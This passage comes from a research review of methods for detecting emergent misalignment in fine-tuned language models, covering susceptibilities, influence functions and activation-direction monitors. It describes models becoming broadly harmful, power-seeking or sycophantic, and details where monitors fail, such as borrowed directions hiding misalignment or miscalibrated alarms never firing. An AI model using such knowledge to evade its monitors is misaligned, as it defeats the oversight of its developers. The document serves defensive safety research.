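| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between two quantities, the rise in overall loss and the token's loss minus the overall loss. It is $-0.02$ for head A and $+0.02$ for head B. Damage to A makes "cat" less probable, so A was helping to predict it, and Baker and colleagues say that A expresses the token. Damage to B makes "cat" more probable, so B was suppressing it.

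The sign is relative, though, because susceptibilities by construction average to zero over all tokens in the training distribution. A small positive value may only mean that a component matters less for this token than for a typical one. If the loss on "cat" had stayed at 1.2 in all three draws, for example, the susceptibility would have been about $+0.007$, even though the head had no effect on that loss. Other researchers had already identified neurons that promote or suppress tokens by measuring the neurons' direct effect on the model's output, and Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between that measure and susceptibilities.

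### Response matrices

The susceptibilities form a table called a response matrix, with one row per token (or dataset) and one column per component. Baker and colleagues look for structure in this matrix with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that vary most across the rows.

A component that accounts for very little of the variance can still distinguish the kinds of token a researcher cares about. Suppose heads A and B have susceptibilities of (4, 6) and (−6, −4) on two repeated phrases, and (6, 4) and (−4, −6) on two word endings. The sum of the two susceptibilities accounts for 96% of the variance, but it can't distinguish repeated phrases from word endings because it is 10 or −10 for both. The difference, B minus A, accounts for the other 4%, and it is 2 for both repeated phrases and −2 for both word endings.

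The result was similar in the 3-million-parameter language model where Hoogland and colleagues had used the LLC to date the formation of induction heads. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and analysed the heads of each layer separately. The first principal component was nearly uniform across heads, explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other, and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit, which all had positive loadings, from the other eleven, which all had negative ones.

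Random signs would produce a split this good in both layers about once in 16,000 tries, and the split recurred in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. The third component partly matched the heads involved in closing brackets, but much less cleanly. The susceptibilities also barely correlated with the tokens' losses, or with the change in loss from switching a head off. This is reassuring because LLC curves can merely reproduce the loss curve. However, the circuit was already known, and a researcher without that knowledge would have had little reason to study a component that explained 0.4% of the variance.

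*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) repeats the measurement over the course of training and plots the susceptibilities in a few dimensions. The plots show the induction circuit emerging as a thickening of the cloud of tokens. They also show a previously undescribed structure, which the paper calls the "spacing fin" and links to counting space characters. The development looked much the same across random seeds.

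### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to a model of 14 million parameters and a much larger sample of 780,000 tokens, with 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. They looked for clusters instead of principal components. They linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities, then searched for groups with few links leading out. A well-separated cluster has low conductance, which is about 0.1 when 10 of every 100 link ends in the group lead outside it.

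The analysis produced 510 clusters of tokens. One contains the contractions 'm and 've after "I", another contains the exponent 2 in formulas, and another contains the words "thus" and "therefore". An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks emphasis, and a decimal point is separate from a full stop. The grouping therefore depends on why a token appears as well as which token it is.

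Gordon and colleagues explain this by breaking down the probability of each continuation in each context into patterns, which they call modes. A token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to those modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar susceptibilities. A mode that the network has not learned adds almost nothing to the sum, so tokens that differ only in that mode have nearly the same susceptibility. On this account, a new cluster during training would mean that the network had begun to respond to another mode.

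Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. Half of the 510 clusters matched a feature. The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, so a cluster without a match might be an artefact or might reflect a difference between the models. They also found that the clusters held together in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the clusters are unlikely to be peculiar to one small network. However, the examples are grammar, mathematics and code, and it is unknown whether harmful intent would form a cluster in a model large enough to represent it.

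### An agent that keeps changing after its behaviour settles

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the mouse-and-cheese game described earlier, where an LLC curve had marked known changes in behaviour. An agent that learns from rewards has no fixed training text, so they perturbed the starting positions instead and used regret in place of loss. For each starting position, they measured how six parts of the network responded.

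In the first two phases, the network responded mainly to positions where the cheese lay up or to the left of the mouse, which fits an agent that always heads for the top-left corner. Responses to the other directions appeared during the transition to the last phase, when the agent learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Early in that phase the positions formed two clusters. Later the clusters merged and the responses shrank. Like the late fall in the agent's LLC, these changes came with almost no change in its policy, so a change in susceptibilities need not mean a change in the agent's goals.

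Elliott and colleagues checked their account in two other ways. First, they altered the agent's activations to steer it away from particular directions. On average, the agent was harder to steer away from the directions that the susceptibilities had singled out. Second, they changed how often certain starting positions occurred in training, and found that the positions prominent in the first phase helped drive the later transition. They discuss how to extend the method to training on human feedback, but their experiments cover only the game.

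### Patterning: testing susceptibilities by retraining

Most results so far match one measurement against another. A match can arise because two quantities grow together during training, or because the researcher had many components to choose from. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) sets a harder test. It uses susceptibilities to choose a change in the training data, then checks whether the network changes as predicted.

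Let $d\mu$ be a list of small changes in the observables and $dh$ a list of small changes in the weights of the training tokens. Up to a constant factor, the response matrix, with one row per observable and one column per token, links the two:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu.$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that produces a desired change in the network. If the desired change lies along one principal component, the data change reweights tokens by how strongly they load on that component. The size of the data change is inversely proportional to the strength of the link between the data and the network along that component, so a weak link requires a large change and magnifies any estimation error.

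Wang and Murfet took the component associated with the induction circuit and selected the tokens with large negative values on it, which mostly belong to repeated phrases. They then retrained the 3-million-parameter model with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly than with a weight of 1. Models trained with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

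This is better evidence than a correlation because the prediction came before the retraining and held in both directions and at several strengths. We would not expect a circuit that merely happened to grow alongside the second principal component to disappear when the experimenters removed these tokens from the loss. But anyone who knew that induction heads predict repeated phrases could have predicted the result without measuring a susceptibility. A sharper test would compare reweighting by susceptibility with reweighting repeated phrases found by a plain text search.

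The other experiment is closer to the problem of misalignment, because two different solutions fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correct. They could do this by checking that the brackets nest properly, or by checking only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules were perfectly accurate on the training set, which contained no strings on which they disagree. However, the counting rule wrongly accepts strings such as `))((`, which the nesting rule rejects.

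Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower LLC, so adding strings that raise the LLC of one rule should push training towards the other. They used this reasoning to build two new training sets and trained 100 networks on each.

| Training set | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
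|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| Strings hard for the nesting rule | raise the LLC of nesting | rose mainly for nesting | 0.004 |
| Strings hard for the counting rule | raise the LLC of counting | fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

Every network learned to count when trained with strings hard for the nesting rule. Training with strings hard for the counting rule led more networks to nest, as intended, but the LLC of the counting rule fell, whereas the susceptibilities had predicted a rise. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. The result supports the free-energy argument, because the gap between the two LLCs moved in favour of nesting, but it is evidence against the accuracy of the susceptibilities.

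Choosing the data also required finished networks of both kinds. For a misalignment fine-tune, this would mean starting with one model that had learned only the narrow task and another that had become broadly harmful.

### Assigning a change to training examples

To investigate which training examples caused a change at some checkpoint, a researcher can compute susceptibilities using the loss on a query, such as one harmful answer, as the observable. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, point out that the same derivative gives a table of influences between examples when the observables are losses on single examples, and a table linking data to components when each observable belongs to a component. For training example $i$ with loss $\ell_i$ and a query with loss $\ell_q$, the Bayesian influence function is $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_q)$ over the localized posterior.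 If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the influence is negative, so giving the example more weight would lower the loss on the query. Repeating the calculation at each checkpoint gives an influence curve for every training example, and the examples whose curves move most around the change are the candidates for its cause.

Classical influence functions address the same question using gradients and the inverse of the matrix of curvatures. They assume that training has reached a minimum and that the inverse exists, but neither usually holds for a neural network partway through training. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced the inverse with the covariance, which exists at any checkpoint. To test this method, they retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and compared the resulting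 losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method, but did worse when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling language models. The Pythia result is more relevant here because misalignment studies also involve fine-tuning language models.

Which method is faster depends on the size of the job. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, while the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Kreer and colleagues could not feasibly run retraining tests at that scale, so the speed comparison does not show how accurate either method is there.

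Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the method to study timing. They argue that influence should peak at a phase transition in the posterior. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the posterior is in the old phase and $1-\pi$ in the new one, and the average losses on two examples differ between the phases by $a$ and $b$. The split adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,ab$$

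to the covariance of the two losses. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, this is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly divided but only 0.095 when 95% of it is in one phase. The peak should be largest for the examples on which the phases disagree most, so it would indicate what had changed as well as when.

The formula requires a posterior that covers both phases, but the sampler used for the measurement stays close to one checkpoint. If it can't reach the other phase, the extra term never appears. Lee and colleagues still saw the measured influence peak in a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. Giving more weight to "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Removing examples for a short period did the most damage when the measured influence was at its peak.

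In Pythia models, the influence of repeated phrases on one another began to grow around step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined, in line with other work on when these models learn induction. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model and gave repeated phrases extra weight at different times. The extra weight sped up the development of induction heads much more when applied as the circuit began to form than when applied earlier. This supports using influence curves for timing, though a rise over thousands of steps is much easier to detect than a change within twenty steps of a fine-tune.

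### Which bad advice matters most

Two attribution studies cover emergent misalignment, but neither uses susceptibilities. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice and scored each example with approximate classical influence functions. They then filtered the data and retrained the model 12 times for each filter. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed it.

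The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a list of the most harmful examples for one model does not fully transfer to another. Models trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples were less misaligned elsewhere, but they also gave bad career advice somewhat less often, so part of the difference came from the narrow task. Paulo and colleagues computed their scores at the last checkpoint, so their results show which examples mattered but not when.

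*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query with a direction in activation space, such as one for "evil", and attributes movement along it to training examples. Filtering training examples by these scores changed how evil the retrained models were at least as much as filtering by ordinary influence scores did. But the researcher must know the direction in advance, while a Bayesian influence function needs only text to use as a query.

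### How to use susceptibilities in a misalignment fine-tune

Nobody appears to have published susceptibilities measured across the checkpoints of a misalignment fine-tune, so using them to locate phase transitions there is only a proposal. The basic procedure would be to perturb the data towards harmful advice at every checkpoint and measure which components respond.

The choice of text needs care. If the model is training on bad medical advice and the perturbation adds more of the same, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and so is every susceptibility. It would be better to perturb towards harmful answers on other subjects, such as money or cars, since emergent misalignment is defined by what happens outside the training topic. Harmless answers to the same questions, matched for length, can serve as a control. For each component the experimenter would subtract one susceptibility from the other:

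$$\chi_{\text{harmful}} - \chi_{\text{harmless}} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\; L_{\text{harmful}} - L_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The original loss cancels on the right-hand side, and so does any response that the two sets of answers share because of their topic. If a broad disposition forms after the model learns the narrow task, as in most of the runs on insecure code, this difference should stay small at first and grow later. It should not grow in a matched benign run.

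The excess loss of a component may be the wrong observable, because a fine-tune that pushes the weights steadily towards harmful answers without changing the curvature much could leave these susceptibilities almost unchanged. Also measuring the loss on harmful answers would cover this case and give the influence of each training example from the same draws.

Computing time is the other constraint. Sampling a 7-billion-parameter model at 40 checkpoints, with 800 steps per checkpoint, was estimated earlier to take about 15 hours. If the adapters in each of 32 layers have to be sampled separately, this rises to about 480 hours, not counting the loss evaluations on the added texts. Sampling all the adapters together would keep the time near 15 hours, but would show only that the network responds, not which layers respond.

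Sampling noise limits what such a measurement could detect. Successive SGLD draws are similar to each other, so 800 draws may provide no more information than 50 independent ones. A correlation estimated from 50 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.14, so true correlations much below 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from zero at a single checkpoint. The measurement also assumes that the sampled networks still work, which they did not in the SGLD runs on Pythia-1B.

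## Tracking known trait directions across checkpoints

A researcher who knows in advance which trait to look for can track it through a fine-tune with far less computation than susceptibilities require. Tracking takes one vector per trait and about a hundred short forward passes per checkpoint, without sampling parameters or generating answers.

### From contrasting prompts to a single number

To extract a direction for harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues gave the original model two kinds of system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). Five prompts described a safe, responsible assistant, and five described one with no safety constraints. They combined each prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model would begin its answer. This produced 150 activation vectors of each kind. If $\bar h^+$ is the average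 for the safe prompts and $\bar h^-$ the average for the others, the trait direction is

$$d = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}.$$

Both averages cover the same questions, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what the activations encode about the questions. Accidental differences between the two sets of system prompts, such as tone, remain. Using five wordings on each side reduces this problem but does not remove it.

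To measure checkpoint $k$, the experimenter runs a fixed set of neutral prompts through it and averages the activations to get $\bar h_k$. The movement along the trait direction since the start of training is

$$\Delta s_k = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d.$$

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the two averages are $(4,5)$ and $(1,1)$. Their difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The original model's average activation on the neutral prompts is $(8,6)$. If a checkpoint's average is $(6,6)$, it has moved by $(-2,0)$, and $\Delta s = -1.2$, a movement away from harmlessness. If another checkpoint's average is $(4,9)$, it has moved by $(-4,3)$, a distance of 5, but $\Delta s = -2.4 + 2.4 = 0$, because the projection doesn't measure movement at right angles to $d$, however large.

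Nghiem and colleagues also divide by the length of the original activation, because typical lengths differ by a factor of about 80 between their models. In the example, that length is 10, so the first checkpoint has moved by −12%.

Measurements along different trait directions are not independent. If a second trait had the direction $(1,0)$, its cosine with $d$ would be 0.6, so any movement along $d$ would also appear as movement 0.6 times as large along the second trait's direction. In all four main models, the directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to overlap with one another and to point away from those for power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. A fall in measured harmlessness therefore does not show that only harmlessness has changed.

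Neutral prompts may not reveal anything about a model trained on bad financial advice. They would if the fine-tune added the same vector $\alpha d$ to every activation, because $\Delta s$ would then equal $\alpha$ on any prompt. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses this possibility. Real fine-tunes are less uniform, but Zhang and colleagues found that activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts shifted in fairly similar directions. These activation shifts differ from the adapter rotations that Rao and colleagues could not reliably match to misalignment.

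### A monitor built on seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues used these projections as an alarm for four open models: LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they extracted the seven directions at one layer. They chose the layer by adding the directions to the activations and checking how much the answers changed while staying coherent. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts on subjects ranging from backpropagation to loneliness, which gave seven numbers.

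To get fine-tunes with known misalignment rates for calibration, they trained each model on insecure code, bad medical advice, harmless mathematics and a mixture with some harmful requests, using three random seeds for each dataset. They then fitted a random forest for each model to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups checkpoints by a series of thresholds on these numbers and predicts the average rate of the training checkpoints in the same group. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

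The test used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and the number sequences that had not misaligned any of the models. The 36 test runs had 13 checkpoints each, or 468 in total. Of these, 217 had a measured misalignment rate above 6%, and the alarm missed 4 of them (1.8%). It also flagged 5 of the other 251 (2.0%).

The seven traits do contain relevant information. When the team replaced them with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, the same kind of forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions it missed 43.9%.

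The traits that change most are not necessarily the most useful to monitor, so a researcher who picks one or two directions by intuition could easily choose badly. Harmlessness and helpfulness changed more than the other traits in the calibration runs, but a monitor that used only these two and power-seeking missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from LLaMA. A monitor that used honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility missed 4, the same number as one that used all seven traits. A monitor that used honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

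The low error rates also depend on using a random forest. With the same seven numbers as input, a linear regression missed 36 dangerous checkpoints and raised 53 false alarms. Boosted trees, which also combine many decision trees, missed 5 and raised 29 false alarms. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the forest to the boosted trees, so the forest's 2.0% false-alarm rate may be partly luck.

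Running the monitor on a new checkpoint takes little computation, but calibrating it takes much more. Each model needed 12 labelled fine-tunes with 156 checkpoints in total, and scoring 72 answers per checkpoint comes to about 11,200 answers. Scoring every checkpoint of a new run directly would take 936 answers, so a developer has to monitor at least 12 further runs before the monitor saves any judging, and more to offset the computation used to train the calibration models.

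### How the alarm compares with behavioural onset

In 24 of the 36 test runs, both the measured and the predicted misalignment rates crossed 6%. The alarm came before behavioural onset in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. On average it was early by 0.4 steps, which is negligible when checkpoints are 10 steps apart. The longest lead was 20 steps and the longest delay was 10.

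The monitor can therefore substitute for questioning the model and takes less compute, but it has little value as an early warning. This is expected, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the forest to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. A forest fitted to the rate 20 steps later might give more warning if the activations contain any information about later misalignment. They may, because all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and none came in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

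The behavioural onset in this comparison is uncertain too, because each checkpoint's rate came from only 72 answers, one per question. With a true rate of 4%, such a sample would exceed the 6% threshold about one time in six, so a difference of one checkpoint between alarm and onset could easily be sampling noise. The alarm agreed well with these noisy labels, which would be unlikely unless most checkpoints had true rates well away from 6%. This suggests that the rate rose quickly once it began to rise.

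### Drift in harmless runs

Nghiem and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the drift in the seven trait measurements at the final checkpoints of the calibration runs, and the first component explained 78.6% of the variance. Movement along this component mainly means less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Plotting that movement over training would be a convenient way to look for a jump.

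Drift along the main axis is a poor guide to misalignment on its own. Two LLaMA fine-tunes ended with almost the same drift, about 49% of the original activation length, but the one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. Their seven-trait profiles differed, so the full set of measurements could distinguish them. This pair is more an illustration than a test, because the insecure-code run was among the data used to calibrate LLaMA's monitor.

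The team ran a better test with matched benign runs. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt in a dataset of reckless sports stories. Training on the reckless answers produced final misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, while training on the benign ones produced at most 0.5%. LLaMA's benign runs still drifted 72% as far as its reckless runs, and Qwen's drifted 65% as far. A researcher who saw only the drift in a benign run might reasonably have concluded that the model was becoming misaligned.

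The seven-trait monitor handled these runs fairly well, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones overall. It did worse on Qwen, where it missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. These were hard cases because Qwen's misalignment rate was never far above 6%.

Drift also accumulates in long harmless runs. All four models remained safe after 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, but an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues largely fixed this by adding the step number and the drift per step to a simpler classifier, which then raised almost no false alarms and caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. Using all seven traits did not always help, and one such version flagged 95% of LLaMA's harmless checkpoints.

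### Changes that require recalibration

The 1.8% and 2.0% error rates apply to new data with the same models and training settings. Other changes raised the error rates, sometimes so much that the alarm never went off. The table gives results for the random forest.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded system prompts for extracting the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
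| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14B), using the smaller models' calibration | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, using the smaller models' calibration | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with its own calibration | 16.4% | 0% |

Transitions are hardest to date in full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. With LoRA the drift grew for about 60 steps, but with full fine-tuning it had levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. An experimenter would need checkpoints every step or two at the start of the run to follow the change. The trait directions remained usable, because the shift pointed in nearly the same direction as under LoRA, with a cosine of at least 0.91 in the dangerous runs.

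The monitor measures movement from the starting point, so it gives zero at step 0 even if the model is already misaligned when fine-tuning begins. In runs that started with a misaligned model, the original monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibration did not produce a reliable one.

The random forest also cannot predict a rate above the highest in its calibration data, because it averages rates it has already seen. When the team removed all the harmful-advice and reckless-sports data from the calibration set, the Qwen and Gemma sets contained no checkpoint above 6%. Both forests therefore missed every dangerous checkpoint. This failure came from the choice of regressor, so it is little evidence about whether the activations had changed.

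### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues had proposed a similar monitor in 2025 using persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to *Where is the Mind?*, they extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by contrasting the model's activations when prompted to show the trait with those when prompted to suppress it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same method, which subtracts one average activation from the other, and says it needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

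*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait vector and how strongly the model showed that trait. It also suggests projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. The correlation does not establish that a vector can date the trait's onset, because a model could move along the vector well before or after its answers change.

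Nghiem and colleagues tested the idea at individual checkpoints. They rebuilt the evil vector for each of their four models, this time from the tokens of evil and helpful responses. They then used movement along that vector to predict the misalignment rate.

| Measurements | Regressor | Missed, of 217 dangerous | Flagged, of 251 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil vector | Linear | 8 | 64 |
| Evil vector | Random forest | 32 | 21 |
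| Seven traits | Linear | 36 | 53 |
| Seven traits | Random forest | 4 | 5 |

The paper compares the evil vector using a linear regressor, which missed 3.7% and falsely flagged 25.5%, with the seven traits using the forest, which did much better. When both used a linear regressor, though, the evil vector missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than the seven traits and raised only slightly more false alarms. The advantage of the seven traits therefore seems to depend on a regressor that can use combinations of them. The evil vector was also measured with only 20 prompts, compared with 115 for the seven traits, which may have made its measurements noisier.

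Later work casts more basic doubt on tracking a single persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, projected fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models onto a misalignment-persona direction. Movement along it was positive under LoRA, shrank at higher ranks, and became negative under full fine-tuning. A monitor watching for a rise along this direction would have recorded a fall under full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues found no such reversal along their main axis, so the sign may depend on the choice of direction or the training data.

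*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the view that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. Original models given only an evil system prompt showed no consistent pattern, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69 in four models. If misalignment is strongest near the training data, averaging the projection over 115 varied prompts could dilute an early change that affects only some of them. Reporting the projection separately for each group of prompts would require no extra measurements.

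### Whether different datasets produce the same direction

An experimenter can also extract a direction from a model that is already misaligned, usually by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues claimed that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with nearly the same direction. According to Li and colleagues' account of that work, the cosine similarities between directions were mostly above 0.8. If this held generally, a developer could take the direction from one published model organism and use it to monitor any fine-tune of the same base model.

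Two independent papers support convergence among datasets of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the activation shifts of three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. Their similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three subjects and ranked its attention heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Restoring the original model's output in each fine-tune's top five heads cut the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine.

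However, all three datasets contain bad advice to people, and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model. Both choices make the directions more likely to be similar.

Li and colleagues varied the format of the data. For instance, they rewrote bad medical advice as code with a function that returned the advice, and insecure code as advice. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. They then compared directions from different fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

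| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

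The directions are similar when the datasets share a conversational format, but mostly differ when one dataset is conversation and the other is code. Even with the same medical content, directions from different formats had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

The experimenters also tested how removing the directions affects behavior. To remove a unit-length direction $v$ from an activation $h$, they replaced $h$ with $h - (h\cdot v)v$. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

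The rise is odd because the two directions are almost perpendicular, and removing an irrelevant direction should have little effect. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that restrains the medical model. The comparison does not include a random direction, so removing many other directions might have the same effect. The low cosines are stronger evidence against a universal direction than the 15.28%, because they appear in two models and several pairs of datasets, while the comparison covers one pair in one model.

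*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that misalignment directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular. The misalignment it studied arises from aligned training data and may work differently, so this result is only weak further evidence against convergence.

Nadaf's other results suggest how both sides could be partly right. He extracted persona directions from the original model by feeding it the same response after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. This produced a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The original model may therefore represent a reckless speaker in much the same way across domains, while the direction extracted from a fine-tuned model also includes the format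 and style of its training data.

This shared structure helps cause misalignment, at least in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Removing it after training instead eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. So even a well-chosen direction may account for only part of a finished model's behaviour.

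### Monitoring with a borrowed direction

Borrowing a direction from another fine-tune is risky unless the two datasets have the same format. Suppose a fine-tune moves activations only along its own misalignment direction, by 10% of their original length. A monitor using a borrowed direction would measure 10% times the cosine between the two directions. With the Olmo figures, a run on financial advice would register as 7.7% along the medical direction, which is still easy to see. A run on insecure code would register as −0.4%, a slight movement towards alignment, even though the model was becoming misaligned. A flat curve along a borrowed direction is therefore not evidence of safety.

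Directions from contrasting prompts avoid part of this problem, because they come from the original model and do not depend on any harmful dataset. However, the trait-space monitor still uses harmful datasets for calibration. Both test datasets that misaligned the models consisted of bad advice, as did part of the calibration set, so the 1.8% miss rate does not show how the monitor would do on an unfamiliar format. When Nghiem and colleagues left all the harmful-advice datasets out of calibration, the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints, but the reckless sports data that remained are also conversational. The best sign of transfer between formats comes from Mistral, where the monitor missed only 1.9% after calibration on insecure code and harmful requests, without the advice or sports data.

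A researcher who only wants to date a past transition can extract the direction from the run's own final checkpoint, which avoids a mismatch between datasets. But if the direction is simply the final model's shift from the original, the projection would rise steadily even if the activations had drifted at random. After $t$ of $T$ random steps in a space of thousands of dimensions, their projection onto the final shift would be about $t/T$ of that shift's length. Taking the direction from a second run with a different seed avoids this problem, because independent random drifts would be nearly perpendicular.

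## What a learning-coefficient measurement would mean in a misalignment fine-tune

No published study appears to have measured the LLC or susceptibilities across the checkpoints of a misalignment fine-tune. Two proposals come closest. In an early 2025 job advertisement, Timaeus said it was investigating uses of refined LLCs, including measuring how reversible safety fine-tuning is and how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety training). Estan Ruiz's undated student project proposal, *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, suggests fine-tuning models with different safety techniques, tracking the LLC through each run, and checking whether the LLC curves relate to jailbreak susceptibility.

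Both proposals concern training that makes a model safer, and neither reports results. For now, researchers have to interpret an LLC curve from a misalignment fine-tune using theory and the LLC curves already measured in other networks.

### The choice of loss

The LLC describes the shape of a particular loss on particular data, so an experimenter has to choose both. The obvious candidates are the fine-tuning loss, the divergence from the checkpoint's own answers on neutral questions, and the loss on held-out misaligned text.

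A one-parameter example shows how they differ. Let $v$ be the log-odds that the model gives a harmful answer to an innocent question outside the training topic, so the chance of a harmful answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Suppose the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on $v$, which is the extreme case of a run in which broad misalignment barely changes the training loss.

| Chance of a harmful answer | Curvature of fine-tuning loss | Curvature of divergence on neutral questions | Loss on held-out harmful text | Slope of that loss |
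|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The fine-tuning loss does not reflect the change because it does not constrain $v$ at any checkpoint. As a result, $v$ adds nothing to the LLC, whether the model is safe or harmful.

Real runs are less extreme, and the LLC measured on the fine-tuning loss could still change if the model found a different way to reach the same loss. For example, the nesting and counting rules in the small bracket networks had equal training loss but different LLCs. The regression transformer is also encouraging, because its LLC fell while its training loss hardly moved.

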